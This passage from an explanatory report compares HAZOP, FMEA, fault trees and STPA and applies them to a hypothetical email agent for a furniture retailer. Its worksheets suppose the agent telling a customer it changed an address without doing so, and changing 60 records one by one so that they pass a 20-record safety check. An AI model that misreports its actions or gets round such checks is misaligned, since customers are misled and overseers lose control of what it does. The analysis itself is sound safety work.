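The node is the handling of one email. Its design intent is that the agent identifies what the customer wants, retrieves that customer's record, makes the requested change once, and replies within an hour. It handles emails from the same customer in the order they arrived. The safeguards are still the mail filter, the 20-record check and the nightly backup. Part of the worksheet might look like this:

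| Parameter and guide word | Deviation | Consequence | Safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction: as well as | The agent also acts on an old request quoted lower down in the email | It cancels an order that the customer had decided to keep | Backup, if someone notices | Separate quoted text from the new message |
| Retrieved context: part of | The search returns only the ten latest orders | The agent tells a customer that an older order does not exist | None | Show the agent how many orders there are |
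| Tool call: no | The agent writes that it has changed an address but sends no command | The sofa goes to the old address | None | Send the reply only after the database confirms the change |
| Tool call: more | A customer reports that her street has a new name, and the agent updates every address with the old name | 60 records change, some of them in other towns | 20-record check? | Count the records changed per email |
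| Permission: more | The agent's database account also allows it to delete records | A mistaken edit can become a lost record | Backup | Remove the right to delete |
| Timing: before | The agent handles a correction before the email that it corrects | The wrong address replaces the right one | None | Queue each customer's emails in order |
| Instruction: intermittent | The agent sometimes reads a vague complaint as a request to close the account | Some customers lose their accounts | Backup, if someone notices | Ask the customer before closing an account |

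The question mark in the fourth row is the most valuable entry. The team first lists the 20-record check as a safeguard, because 60 is more than 20. Then someone asks how the agent would make the changes. If it sends 60 separate commands, each affects only one record, and the check lets them all through. The roof tank in the cooling-water example similarly looked adequate until the team followed the flow.

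Classical guide words are enough for the first six rows. Applying "other than" to the retrieved context would also reveal the confusion between the two customers called Maria Lopez. "Before", which Molloy and McDermid dropped for perception, is useful again because the agent's actions change the database and their order affects the result.

The guide word "intermittent" does add something, because a language model's output varies from run to run and a team that considers one email at a time may miss an occasional failure. Suppose the agent misreads a certain kind of complaint one time in ten and closes the customer's account. A tester who tries such a message once has a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault. Trying it 20 times gives an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. With 20 such complaints a day, the retailer would close about two accounts a day by mistake.

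Chambers's guide words add less here. "Misinterpretation" of an instruction is a form of "other than", although it may help the team think of causes. "Overconfidence" would lead the team to consider an agent that finds two matching customers and picks one without asking. The team could also find that case with "no" if it had listed "question to the customer" as a parameter. "Drift" resembles the clogged strainer, which the team found under "less flow". If the retailer tracks how often the agent asks customers for clarification, "less" covers a gradual decline after the supplier changes the model. Without such a measure, the team could write "drift" on the worksheet but could not detect it.

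To think of a case like the renamed street, someone on the team has to know, or guess, that an agent might generalise from one customer's request to everyone else's. The guide words don't supply that knowledge. A team of database engineers who had never seen a language model run commands could go through the same words and produce a much less useful table.

### Whether an AI system has a design intent

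The main objection to applying HAZOP to AI systems is that a general-purpose model has no design intent to depart from. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) rejected HAZOP for similar reasons in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, when choosing methods to analyse a coding agent inside an AI company. In their view, HAZOP assumes well-defined parts with a clear purpose and does not suit situations with an adversary.

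The objection seems right for a model on its own. A developer may intend a model to be helpful and honest, but "less helpful" does not identify a deviation that a team can trace to causes and consequences. For example, a poem about closing a bank account could be a success or a failure, depending on what someone wanted.

Each deployment arguably has a design intent, even if the model does not. This holds for the email agent, though better for some parameters than for others. The retailer can state which records the agent may change, what its account may do, and in what order it should handle messages, and a program can check all of these.

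Deviations are harder to identify when the design intent depends on a customer's instructions. Suppose a customer writes, "I've had enough, take me off your list." She may want to leave the mailing list or close her account, and two sensible supervisors could disagree about whether closing it was a deviation. The retailer can avoid this disagreement by narrowing the design intent so that the agent must always ask before it closes an account. A team can then check whether the agent asked, although customers whose requests were clear will receive some extra emails. In this case, the HAZOP improves the design intent as well as testing the design against it.

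The reply is weaker for broader deployments. Carlucci and colleagues consider an agent that can change a company's code and infrastructure, and perhaps the systems that train and test AI models. Its users want something different every day. The company can still set limits, such as requiring a person to review code before it enters the main codebase, and a team could ask what happens if there is no review or only part of one. But most of what the agent does would fall outside any node that a team could describe with figures. Carlucci and colleagues also worry about safeguards that weaken gradually through ordinary work, which gives a team no distinct failure to start from.

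A HAZOP also needs a frozen design, but the supplier can replace the model after the study. Most rows in the email agent's HAZOP would still apply, because changing the wrong customer's record is a deviation whichever model does it, although the causes and likelihood may change. An analysis of the layers inside a network would have to start again. This is a reason to treat the model as a single part whose output could be almost anything, and to study what happens when that output reaches the database. A HAZOP of this kind is sound for a narrow deployment but provides little information about the model in general.

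### AI as the hazard analyst

Engineers have also begun to use language models to carry out hazard analyses, with mixed results. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026), only 19 to 37 per cent of the models' scenarios made sense, and most of the proposed safeguards were procedures. That is not much better than the 10 to 30 per cent that Pasman and Rogers gave for an automated system from around 2000, though the two studies may have judged scenarios differently. The models are attractive because of their low cost, with the cheapest producing a worksheet for about one cent.

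*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer models on hazard analyses of unintended acceleration from the car industry. The models usually named the people at risk correctly but did much worse at assigning the official risk level. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 on a measure that weights rare and common levels equally. Asking the models to reason step by step made one serious error more common, raising the share of hazardous cases they placed below the lowest safety level from 14.9 to 41.0 per cent.

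These results may improve with better models. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) had an AI hazard-analysis tool examine its own design to see whether it would arrive at the safety rules they had written for such tools. It recovered 26 of the 29 rules with a stronger pair of models and 15 with a weaker pair. The rules address familiar faults of these tools, such as citing safety standards that do not exist and writing requirements too vague to test.

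Even a good AI-drafted hazard list could make the engineers who review it less thorough. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that engineers who start from an AI's list tend to think in its categories, spend most of their time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard not on it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also allow less time for the review. Siddique illustrates the effect with assumed numbers, not observations of real teams. In the example, an engineer alone finds 85 per cent of hazards and the AI alone finds 65 per cent. Together they find 68 per cent if the engineer reviews the AI's draft, but 90 per cent if the engineer finishes a list first and then asks the AI what is missing. By Siddique's formula, starting from the AI's draft does harm unless the AI alone finds about 84 per cent (the paper gives 74 per cent, apparently a slip). Siddique calls for controlled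 trials to measure the effect. Until then, asking engineers to write their own list first is an easy precaution.

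## Component failure: FMEA, fault trees and failure rates

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists a system's components, writes down how each could fail, and works out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. A fault tree traces one unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it. Aviation engineers use both methods, partly to estimate whether a disaster is rare enough to accept. Such estimates are hard to make for a neural network, which can produce a harmful output when none of its parts has broken.

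### FMEA step by step

The US armed forces used an early form of FMEA in the 1940s, and the aerospace industry made it a formal procedure in the 1960s. NASA's *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966) gave guidelines for finding the hardware that contributed most to unreliability and crew danger in the Apollo programme. Apollo's design policy was that "no single failure shall mean loss of crew", which engineers could apply only by examining the failures one at a time. The US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980) replaced an earlier standard for ships. Criticality analysis is an extra step in which the analyst ranks the failures by how much they matter.

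In an FMEA of the reactor from the HAZOP example, the analyst lists the parts of the cooling system and what each part does. The analyst then lists each part's failure modes, the ways it can fail. A valve, for instance, can stick open, stick shut or leak. For each one, the analyst records the causes, the effect on the whole reactor, and how the operators would notice.

In the version that car makers long used, the team then gives each failure mode three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect is, and occurrence measures how often the failure happens. Detection measures how likely the failure is to go unnoticed, so a high rating is bad. The product of the three is the *risk priority number*, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. Part of the table might look like this, if one temperature sensor serves both the control valve and the 90 °C alarm:

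| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roof tank valve | Sticks shut | None until the pump stops; then the reactor has no cooling | 9 | 3 | 9 | 243 |
| Temperature sensor | Reads too low | The control valve closes, the reactor overheats and the alarm stays silent | 9 | 3 | 3 | 81 |
| Cooling pump | Stops | The roof tank takes over | 4 | 5 | 2 | 40 |

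The sensor gets a low detection rating because the low-flow alarm that the HAZOP team added would still sound. The stuck tank valve is a latent failure, the FAA's term for one that nobody notices when it happens. If an operator tests the valve by opening it once a month, its detection rating might fall from 9 to 3 and its risk priority number to 81.

FMEA has limits even for ordinary hardware. The FAA warns that analysts usually cover only the dominant failure modes and can miss obscure ones, such as an intermittent short circuit that stops a monitor from detecting a fault. Modern microchips also have too many parts to analyse one by one. Engineers therefore often analyse a unit's functions instead and make up for the lost detail with pessimistic assumptions, such as assuming that every failure of the unit leads to the outcome they are worried about.

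### A flaw in the risk priority number

Chambers includes a table of this kind for the driverless factory vehicle. Like the HAZOP worksheet for the same vehicle, it is a conceptual example:

| Failure mode | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vision system misreads its surroundings | 9 | 5 | 7 | 315 |
| Contaminated training data degrades the vehicle's behaviour | 8 | 3 | 9 | 216 |
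| The route planner fails to settle on an action | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
| An attacker feeds false input to the sensors | 10 | 2 | 8 | 160 |

The failure with the highest severity, false sensor input, comes last on the list. It can make the vehicle miss a real obstacle, while the listed effects of the planner's failure are poor routes, erratic movements and longer journeys. A team that worked down the list would deal with the planner first.

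The ranking is also sensitive to small changes in the ratings. Raising the attack's occurrence rating from 2 to 3 would increase its risk priority number to 240 and move it from last place to second, but nobody can estimate how often someone will attack a factory vehicle precisely enough to tell a 2 from a 3.

FMEA ratings are ranks, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. A severity of 10 may stand for a death and a severity of 5 for a damaged pallet, but a death is not twice as bad as a damaged pallet. In an example from Quality Digest (2020), a defect that can kill a customer is rated 10, 8 and 3, and one that can only annoy a customer is rated 3, 8 and 10, yet both score 240.

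Car makers had partly addressed this problem by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of its score. That rule would have caught the attack on the sensors. AIAG (2019), an American car industry group, then announced a joint handbook with its German counterpart that replaces the risk priority number with "Action Priority". Teams now look up the combination of ratings in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. Chambers's table shows that the old number was still in use for AI six years later.

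### Fault trees

In an FMEA, the analyst considers failures one at a time and so can miss harm that requires two of them together. A fault tree covers such combinations. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works down through its causes, joining them with an AND gate if all of them must happen and an OR gate if any one is enough. The analyst stops at failures whose rates are known or can be estimated.

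Here is a small tree for the reactor, with invented figures:

- **The reactor loses all cooling** (AND)
  - **The main supply stops** (OR)
    - Power cut: 0.3 times a year
    - Pump breakdown: 0.2 times a year
  - **The backup does not work when needed** (OR)
    - The tank valve sticks shut: 2 per cent
    - The non-return valve sticks open: 2 per cent
    - The tank is empty: 1 per cent

An OR gate adds small probabilities, and an AND gate multiplies them. The main supply stops 0.5 times a year, and the backup fails 5 per cent of the time. The reactor therefore loses all cooling 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 times a year, or about once in 40 years. Without the non-return valve that the HAZOP team recommended, the tank water would drain away almost every time the main supply stopped, and the reactor would lose its cooling about once every two years.

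The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose the tank valve needs mains electricity to open. Every power cut then disables both the pump and the backup, and the reactor loses its cooling about once every three years. For this reason the FAA counts a set of failures as a single failure unless someone can show they are independent.

### One in a billion flight hours

The FAA's 2024 guidance for large aircraft sets the acceptable rate of a failure according to its effects. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. One that could seriously injure or kill a small number of people may happen about once in 10 million. A catastrophic failure, which kills more than one person and usually destroys the aircraft, may happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

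The target of one in a billion per flight hour goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They decided the new aircraft should have fewer than one severe accident from system faults per 10 million hours. To avoid adding up every hazard, they assumed an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours. The target therefore applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately, and it comes from round numbers. The FAA says it has kept the figure because the resulting level of safety in service is still acceptable.

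The same rules also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, so a low calculated probability is not enough. Designers therefore usually reach the target through an AND gate. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present one-thousandth of the time, and a second component fails once in a million flight hours. If the two are independent, they coincide once in a billion hours. Engineers have a realistic chance of measuring each of the two rates, but not the combined one.

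### What testing can show

Suppose a system has the same small probability *p* of failing in each hour. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−*pn*). The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which *n* hours without failure would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Solving e^(−*pn*) = 0.05 gives *pn* = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is 3/*n*. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes this "Rule of Three" as very accurate for large *n*. By the same rule, fifteen years without an accident at a chemical plant gives an upper bound of 3/15 per year, so the record cannot rule out a rate of one accident every five years.

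Engineers would need about 3 billion hours without a failure to show, by testing alone, that the failure happens less than once in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would take about 342 years to log those hours.

Debugging records do not offer a practical way to show that software is reliable enough for aviation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli took data on how the failure rates of six programs fell as programmers removed bugs, and extended the trends to the failure rate that aviation requires. Finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach that rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

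Testing can support more modest claims. Littlewood calculates in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) that about 4,600 failure-free demands give 99 per cent confidence that a protection system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 requires about 46,000. Engineers ran a test of about that size on the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. But the test cases did not match the demands the reactor would make in practice, and the experts who weighed all the evidence accepted only the weaker claim of one in 1,000.

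Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should measure software reliability where they can, because they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. Ashmore shows that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case, but doubts that it is practical in every case. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli's result, which concerns extremely low failure rates.

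Butler and Finelli also note that if a system receives only one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, even an extremely low failure rate becomes measurable in about 16 months. This exception doesn't help much with flight controls, which process ten or more inputs a second. It looks more promising for AI agents, because a company can test many copies of an agent at once. But someone must still decide whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

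### An agent with a million tasks a day

Suppose the supplier of the email agent runs it for 1,000 retailers, and it performs a million tasks a day. The supplier checks every task and finds no harmful ones. The rule of three then gives these bounds:

| Time without a failure | Upper bound per task | Rate that the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 in a million | 3 failures a day |
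| 30 days | 1 in 10 million | 1 failure every 10 days |
| 1 year | 8 in a billion | 1 failure every 4 months |
| 8.2 years | 1 in a billion | 1 failure every 2.7 years |

The number of tasks cancels out, so however busy the agent is, a clean record of any length cannot rule out an average of three failures per period of that length. If the agent handles a million tasks a day, a million tasks without a failure cannot rule out an average of three failures a day.

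The calculation includes only tasks that someone has checked. If the supplier's reviewers check 1,000 of the day's million tasks and find nothing wrong, the upper bound is 3 in 1,000, so there could still be 3,000 harmful tasks a day.

If the agent's true failure rate were higher than the bound, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. The bound rests on the assumptions that the tasks are independent, that the reviewers notice every failure, and that future tasks come from the same mix as past ones.

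A mix of mostly easy tasks can hide a weakness. Perhaps only 200 of the day's million emails come from customers who share a name with someone else. For those emails, the bound is 3 in 200, or 1.5 per cent. If one retailer buys a competitor and merges the customer lists, shared names become more common and the overall failure rate may rise, even though the model is the same. Littlewood points out that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that engineers cannot predict its reliability in one environment by testing it in another.

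A new model also invalidates the bound. Littlewood advises engineers to treat a program as new after every bug fix and count only the failure-free time since then, because the fix may have introduced a worse fault. Retraining a network can change its response to any input, so the case for restarting the count is stronger. To keep a one-in-a-billion claim based on ordinary use, the supplier would have to leave the model unchanged for more than eight years to collect the evidence.

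### What fails in a neural network

When a pump breaks down, something in it has changed. But when the email agent closes the wrong Maria Lopez's account, its weights (the numbers it learned in training) are the same as when it handled the previous email correctly. The computer has also done the arithmetic correctly, so an engineer who inspected every component would find no fault.

The FAA's terms do not quite fit this case. The FAA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part "no longer functions as intended", and an error as a mistake by the crew, the maintenance staff or the developers. The agent still does everything it did before, and no developer wrote a faulty line of code to find and correct. Calling the training a mistake would make every imperfect model a developer's error, and the term would no longer help to locate the problem.

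Conventional software has part of the same difficulty. Butler and Finelli point out that software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the beginning, and it either meets its specification or does not. A language model has no specification detailed enough to settle whether most of its outputs are correct. Bloomfield and Rushby write that developers must therefore rely on methods such as random testing, which "deliver very low confidence".

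"Internal error" is a useful term here because it refers to the harmful behaviour and does not require a broken part. The retailer can count how often the agent changes the wrong record without knowing why. Littlewood argues that failure rates make sense even for conventional software, to which Australia's defence regulator assigns no likelihood of failure. A fault in the code may stay the same, but nobody knows when an input will next trigger it, so failures in use are still a matter of probability. The agent's errors are too, because they depend on which emails customers send.

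AI systems also have components that fail in the ordinary sense. A disk can corrupt the file that stores a model's weights, or a server can cut off the end of a long email. FMEA is well suited to such failures.

### FMEA applied to AI

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) was an early proposal to use FMEA on AI, as part of a company's internal audit of a system before release. One of its examples was an imaginary photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. A failure mode might be that the camera misses the smiles of some groups of people more often than others. No part of the booth would be broken, so a team would have to define that failure by its effect on customers.

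Chambers's 2025 table mixes several kinds of entry. "The vision system misreads its surroundings" describes how a function can fail. Contaminated training data is a possible cause of that failure, and false sensor input is an attack. A team that lists a failure and its cause in separate rows may count the same risk twice.

Chambers also draws a fault tree for a collision but assigns no probabilities, and a probability for "algorithmic blind spots" would be hard to estimate. The tree is still informative because insufficient or biased training data appears on two branches. A designer who treated those branches as independent would underestimate the risk.

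A retailer could adapt the aviation approach to microchips by treating the whole model as one component and assuming that it will at some point issue any command its account allows. The retailer would then analyse what each command could do to the database, without needing a theory of why the model fails. As with the ban on catastrophic single failures, the retailer would have to make sure that no single command could cause a disaster, however rarely the model made a mistake.

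An AND gate would also make the testing manageable. Suppose the retailer wants fewer than one wrongful mass change per 100 million tasks. Showing this directly would take about 300 million failure-free tasks. Alternatively, the retailer could show that the model attempts such a change less than once in 100,000 tasks, and that the 20-record check lets through fewer than one attempt in 1,000. That would take about 300,000 clean tasks and 3,000 clean trials of the check. But the agent can make a change like the renamed street one record at a time, so the check would let every attempt through instead of fewer than one in 1,000.

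### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system doing its job, such as a switch that closes a valve when a tank is full. The main general standard, IEC 61508, was written for conventional electronics and software. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British engineering institution, states that the methods used to build AI differ greatly from those that conventional safety standards recommend. Developers must therefore argue for the safety of an AI component in some other way. The IET offers its guidance as a supplement to IEC 61508 and warns that following the guidance may not be enough to comply with the law.

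The international standards bodies began with a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The 20-record check resembles the second of these, since it is an ordinary program that limits what a model can do. This use is probably the easiest to justify, because engineers can apply existing standards to the part that provides the protection.

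A technical specification with the same title, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will add requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 covers the same three uses, and developers are meant to apply it alongside existing functional-safety standards. ISO/IEC registered the work on Part 1 in May 2024. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

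## Unsafe control without a broken part: STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding commands that cause harm in particular situations, even when nothing in the system is broken. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed it in the early 2000s. Engineers in aviation, defence and car making now use it widely, while most chemical companies still rely on HAZOP.

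### Accidents as a loss of control

FMEA and fault trees trace an accident back to things that failed. Leveson argues that many modern accidents do not fit this pattern because they come from interactions among parts that each work as specified. Since the 1970s, computers have taken over direct control of most plants and vehicles, and a program does what its developers wrote, even when that is wrong. Operators now mostly supervise software instead of turning valves themselves, so their mistakes often come from misunderstanding what the software is doing.

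The theory behind STPA, called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller uses this feedback to form a picture of the process's state, called the *process model*, and bases its next command on that model. If the model is wrong, the controller can give a harmful command even if its logic is faultless.

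*A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017) gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed on landing. Thrust reversers help an aircraft stop on the ground but are dangerous in the air, so the software blocked them until it detected a landing. One of its conditions was a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear leg. Because this landing was unusual, the software's process model still had the aircraft in flight after touchdown. The software followed its rules and kept the reversers blocked, and the pilots could not override it. The reversers deployed nine seconds after touchdown, and the aircraft ran off the runway and caught fire.

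### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAXs, and in both an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high relative to the oncoming air. If that angle became too steep, MCAS moved the tail surface to lower the nose. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

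On the Lion Air flight, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high because of a faulty calibration. That was the only component failure. The flight computer compared the reading with the limit and moved the tail, as specified. The unsafe control began when MCAS commanded the nose down on an aircraft that was not close to stalling. The sensor on the other side of the nose gave a very different reading, but MCAS did not compare the two. Whenever the pilots trimmed the nose back up, MCAS waited five seconds and started again. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

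The pilots were also controllers, and they had a poor understanding of what was happening. Their manuals did not describe MCAS, and the false reading set off several other warnings at once. Boeing had classed an unintended activation as "major", a category the FAA allows about once in 100,000 flight hours, because it assumed pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. A fault tree built on that assumption could have given the wrong answer even if its arithmetic was correct.

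A working sensor would have saved the Lion Air flight, but MCAS would have issued the same commands at the next false reading, as it did in Ethiopia. Boeing kept the same sensors and changed MCAS. It now compares both sensors' readings, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it back up.

An older method such as FMEA could have found the danger in this case. "Sensor reads too high" is a natural entry in an FMEA, and an analyst could have followed its effects through the software and the cockpit. The A320 accident is better evidence for Leveson's claim, because an FMEA would have had no failed part to start from.

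### One command, four steps

STPA has four steps. Suppose the furniture retailer's email agent can put a customer's deliveries on hold, for example while she is on holiday.

In the first step, the team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss is a customer's ruined furniture, and the corresponding hazard is a delivery on its way to an address where nobody can receive it. STPA uses "hazard" more narrowly than process engineers usually do, to mean only a state that the system should never be in. An uncontrolled release of propane would count, but a stock of propane would not, because the plant needs it.

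In the second step, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The supervisor instructs the agent, the agent changes the customer database, and a warehouse program reads the database and sends out the vans. The agent gets feedback from database records and customers' emails. The supervisor sees complaints and any command that the 20-record check has held for approval.

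In the third step, the team takes each command and asks when it would be unsafe. STPA recognises four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Unsafe control action | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The agent places no hold although the customer has said she will be away | A sofa stands in the rain for a week |
| Given when harmful | The agent places a hold when the customer only asked whether she could have one | The bed she needs on Friday does not come |
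| Wrong time or order | The agent places the hold after the van has left | The customer believes she has a hold, but the driver delivers anyway |
| Wrong duration | The hold continues after the customer is back | Her order stays in the warehouse |

The last type applies only to commands that have a duration, so the team would leave that row empty for a command such as closing an account. The team can also reverse each entry to get a safety requirement, for instance that the agent must not promise a hold once the van has left.

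In the fourth step, the team works out how each unsafe control action could come about. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, sort the possibilities by the part of the control loop that goes wrong. Their example is an engineer who fails to withdraw a faulty software release. For the missing hold, the four classes might look like this:

- **The controller decides badly.** The customer writes that she is off to Spain until the 20th, and the agent treats this as small talk.
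- **The feedback is inadequate.** She put the dates in an attachment, which the mail filter removed.
- **The command does not arrive.** The agent sends it, but the database times out.
- **The process does not respond.** The database records the hold, but the warehouse program drew up its delivery list the night before.

The team can also use "wrong duration" to find an accident in which every part works. Suppose the warehouse program cancels any order that has been on hold for 30 days, to free the stock. A customer asks for a six-week hold on a table. The agent places the hold, the warehouse program cancels the order on day 30, and someone else buys the last table. The agent, the database and the warehouse program have all followed their instructions. The HAZOP of the agent would probably have missed this, because its node covered only the handling of one email, up to the reply.

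STPA's four types of unsafe control action overlap a good deal with HAZOP's guide words. "Not given" is close to "no", and "wrong time or order" covers "early", "late", "before" and "after". The larger difference is that an STPA team starts from losses and doesn't need a design intent for the language model. The need for one is the main obstacle to using HAZOP on AI. An STPA team also has to ask what information each controller has. But someone on the team must still find out about the 30-day rule, because filling in a table won't reveal it.

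### Google's experience

Google has used STPA on software with no physical process to control. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers describe an outage in 2021. A program at Google monitors how much computing capacity each internal service uses and lowers the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The program received a usage figure that was far too low for one critical service, and calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. The program delayed cuts by several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody had set it up to notify anyone. The cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

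The developers had worked hard on calculating quotas and much less on the feedback the calculation used. Google's engineers have found this imbalance in many of their systems. The waiting period was a safeguard, but it depended on a person who received no information. The retailer would make the same mistake if the warehouse program waited a week before cancelling an order but alerted nobody during that time.

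The causes of an outage are easier to find after it happens, so flaws found before release are better evidence that STPA works. Thomas and colleagues report that one analysis took 26 engineer-hours and found seven critical flaws in a design that Google had approved and was ready to ship. They believe it prevented an outage for every user in a region. Nobody can verify that, and later testing might have caught some of the flaws, but the ordinary design review had missed all seven. According to the USENIX article, other analyses have each taken weeks of an engineer's time and found hundreds of scenarios in total. Google reported these successes itself and did not say how many analyses found little.

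Google has had more trouble spreading the method. Holthaus recounts in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that training began in 2021 with a class of 40. When Google later offered a three-day workshop, about half of those who registered came, and most attendees did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. The hardest skill to teach was choosing the right level of detail for the control structure. A typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, while a data-flow diagram of the same kind of system can have more than 100. In one case, four boxes were enough to show that a controller lacked the information it needed for its decisions.

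### Comparisons with FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They had 21 engineering and computing students at the University of Stuttgart use the methods to write software safety requirements. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used all three methods, with a different system for each method: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision.

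| Method | Share of all requirements found | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", but its three figures add up to 100 per cent, so each is one method's share of all the requirements found. The figures don't account for requirements that every group missed. STPA produced about 36 per cent more requirements than FMEA but took 23 per cent longer, so it produced only about 10 per cent more per minute. The STPA groups may also have run out of time, because the limit was two hours.

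Each method's result rests on only three group reports, written by students with two hours of training in that method. The experiment counted requirements without weighing their importance. Still, it suggests that beginners can use STPA productively, and that fault trees, which are not really meant for listing what software must do, are a poor tool for it.

Leveson compares STPA with HAZOP using a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a fertiliser plant. Before start-up, an experienced team carried out a HAZOP of the plant's carbon dioxide removal system and recommended 436 actions. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The automation should have cut off a supply of seal gas when another unit shut down, but nobody had specified this, and the HAZOP had not identified the omission. A separate team then applied STPA to the same system without knowing about the fire, using only information from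 before start-up. It found the problem with fewer than half as many people as the HAZOP and in less than half the time.

This is a stronger test than the student experiment, because both teams were experts and the flaw was real. But the researchers chose a plant where HAZOP was already known to have missed a flaw, so HAZOP could not do better than STPA on that flaw. A fair estimate would also need plants where a HAZOP had caught the dangerous flaw, to see how often STPA would miss it. Leveson, who invented STPA, says that scientific comparisons in the process industries are only beginning, and that many earlier ones compared HAZOP experts with STPA novices.

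### Leveson's case against the older methods

Leveson's main example from the process industries is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and warmed it with liquid ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that the catalyst and ethylbenzene could not react. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The two did react, and produced gas. When the liquid level rose, an automatic system closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded.

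All the protective equipment worked as designed, so a fault tree that multiplied the failure rates of the valves and alarms would have missed the accident. Leveson raises this objection to standard risk calculations in general. In STAMP, risk depends on how well the controls keep a system within its safe limits, and component failure rates are only part of that.

Leveson also objects that the older methods come too late. They need a fairly detailed design, whereas STPA can start from a rough concept. By the time a detailed design exists, major changes are so expensive that people hope the analysis will find nothing serious. She cites the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review found that the safety work had been done to show that the aircraft was safe.

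HAZOP users have a good reply to much of this. As Leveson acknowledges, HAZOP looks for deviations as well as failures. A competent team considering "no flow" in the gas line at Moerdijk would trace it to the valve that closed the line. The accident happened during a start-up, and HAZOP specialists already recommend studying start-ups separately. The decisive mistake was the belief that the catalyst was harmless, and an STPA team that shared this belief would have had little reason to list "apply heat" as an unsafe command. Shell also had a procedure for reviewing changes, but people did not follow it properly.

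A columnist in JPT, a petroleum industry magazine, believes that STPA would have prevented the Bhopal disaster and that a typical HAZOP would not have. However, Leveson notes that economic pressure led the plant to switch off its refrigeration. A better analysis might have warned against this, but managers would still have had to act on the warning.

Risk calculations can also help an owner with a limited budget decide which of 50 scenarios to deal with first. STPA does not rank them. The reactor's fault tree showed how much difference one non-return valve would make, which is useful to know even if the tree leaves out some causes.

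These replies are weakest where software controls the system. The missing cut-off at the fertiliser plant was not on any drawing, so the HAZOP team had no item to examine, and most of what an AI agent does is equally hard to draw as a flow. For a system such as the email agent, STPA seems the better first analysis, with failure rates used only for the parts that have them.

### STPA applied to AI

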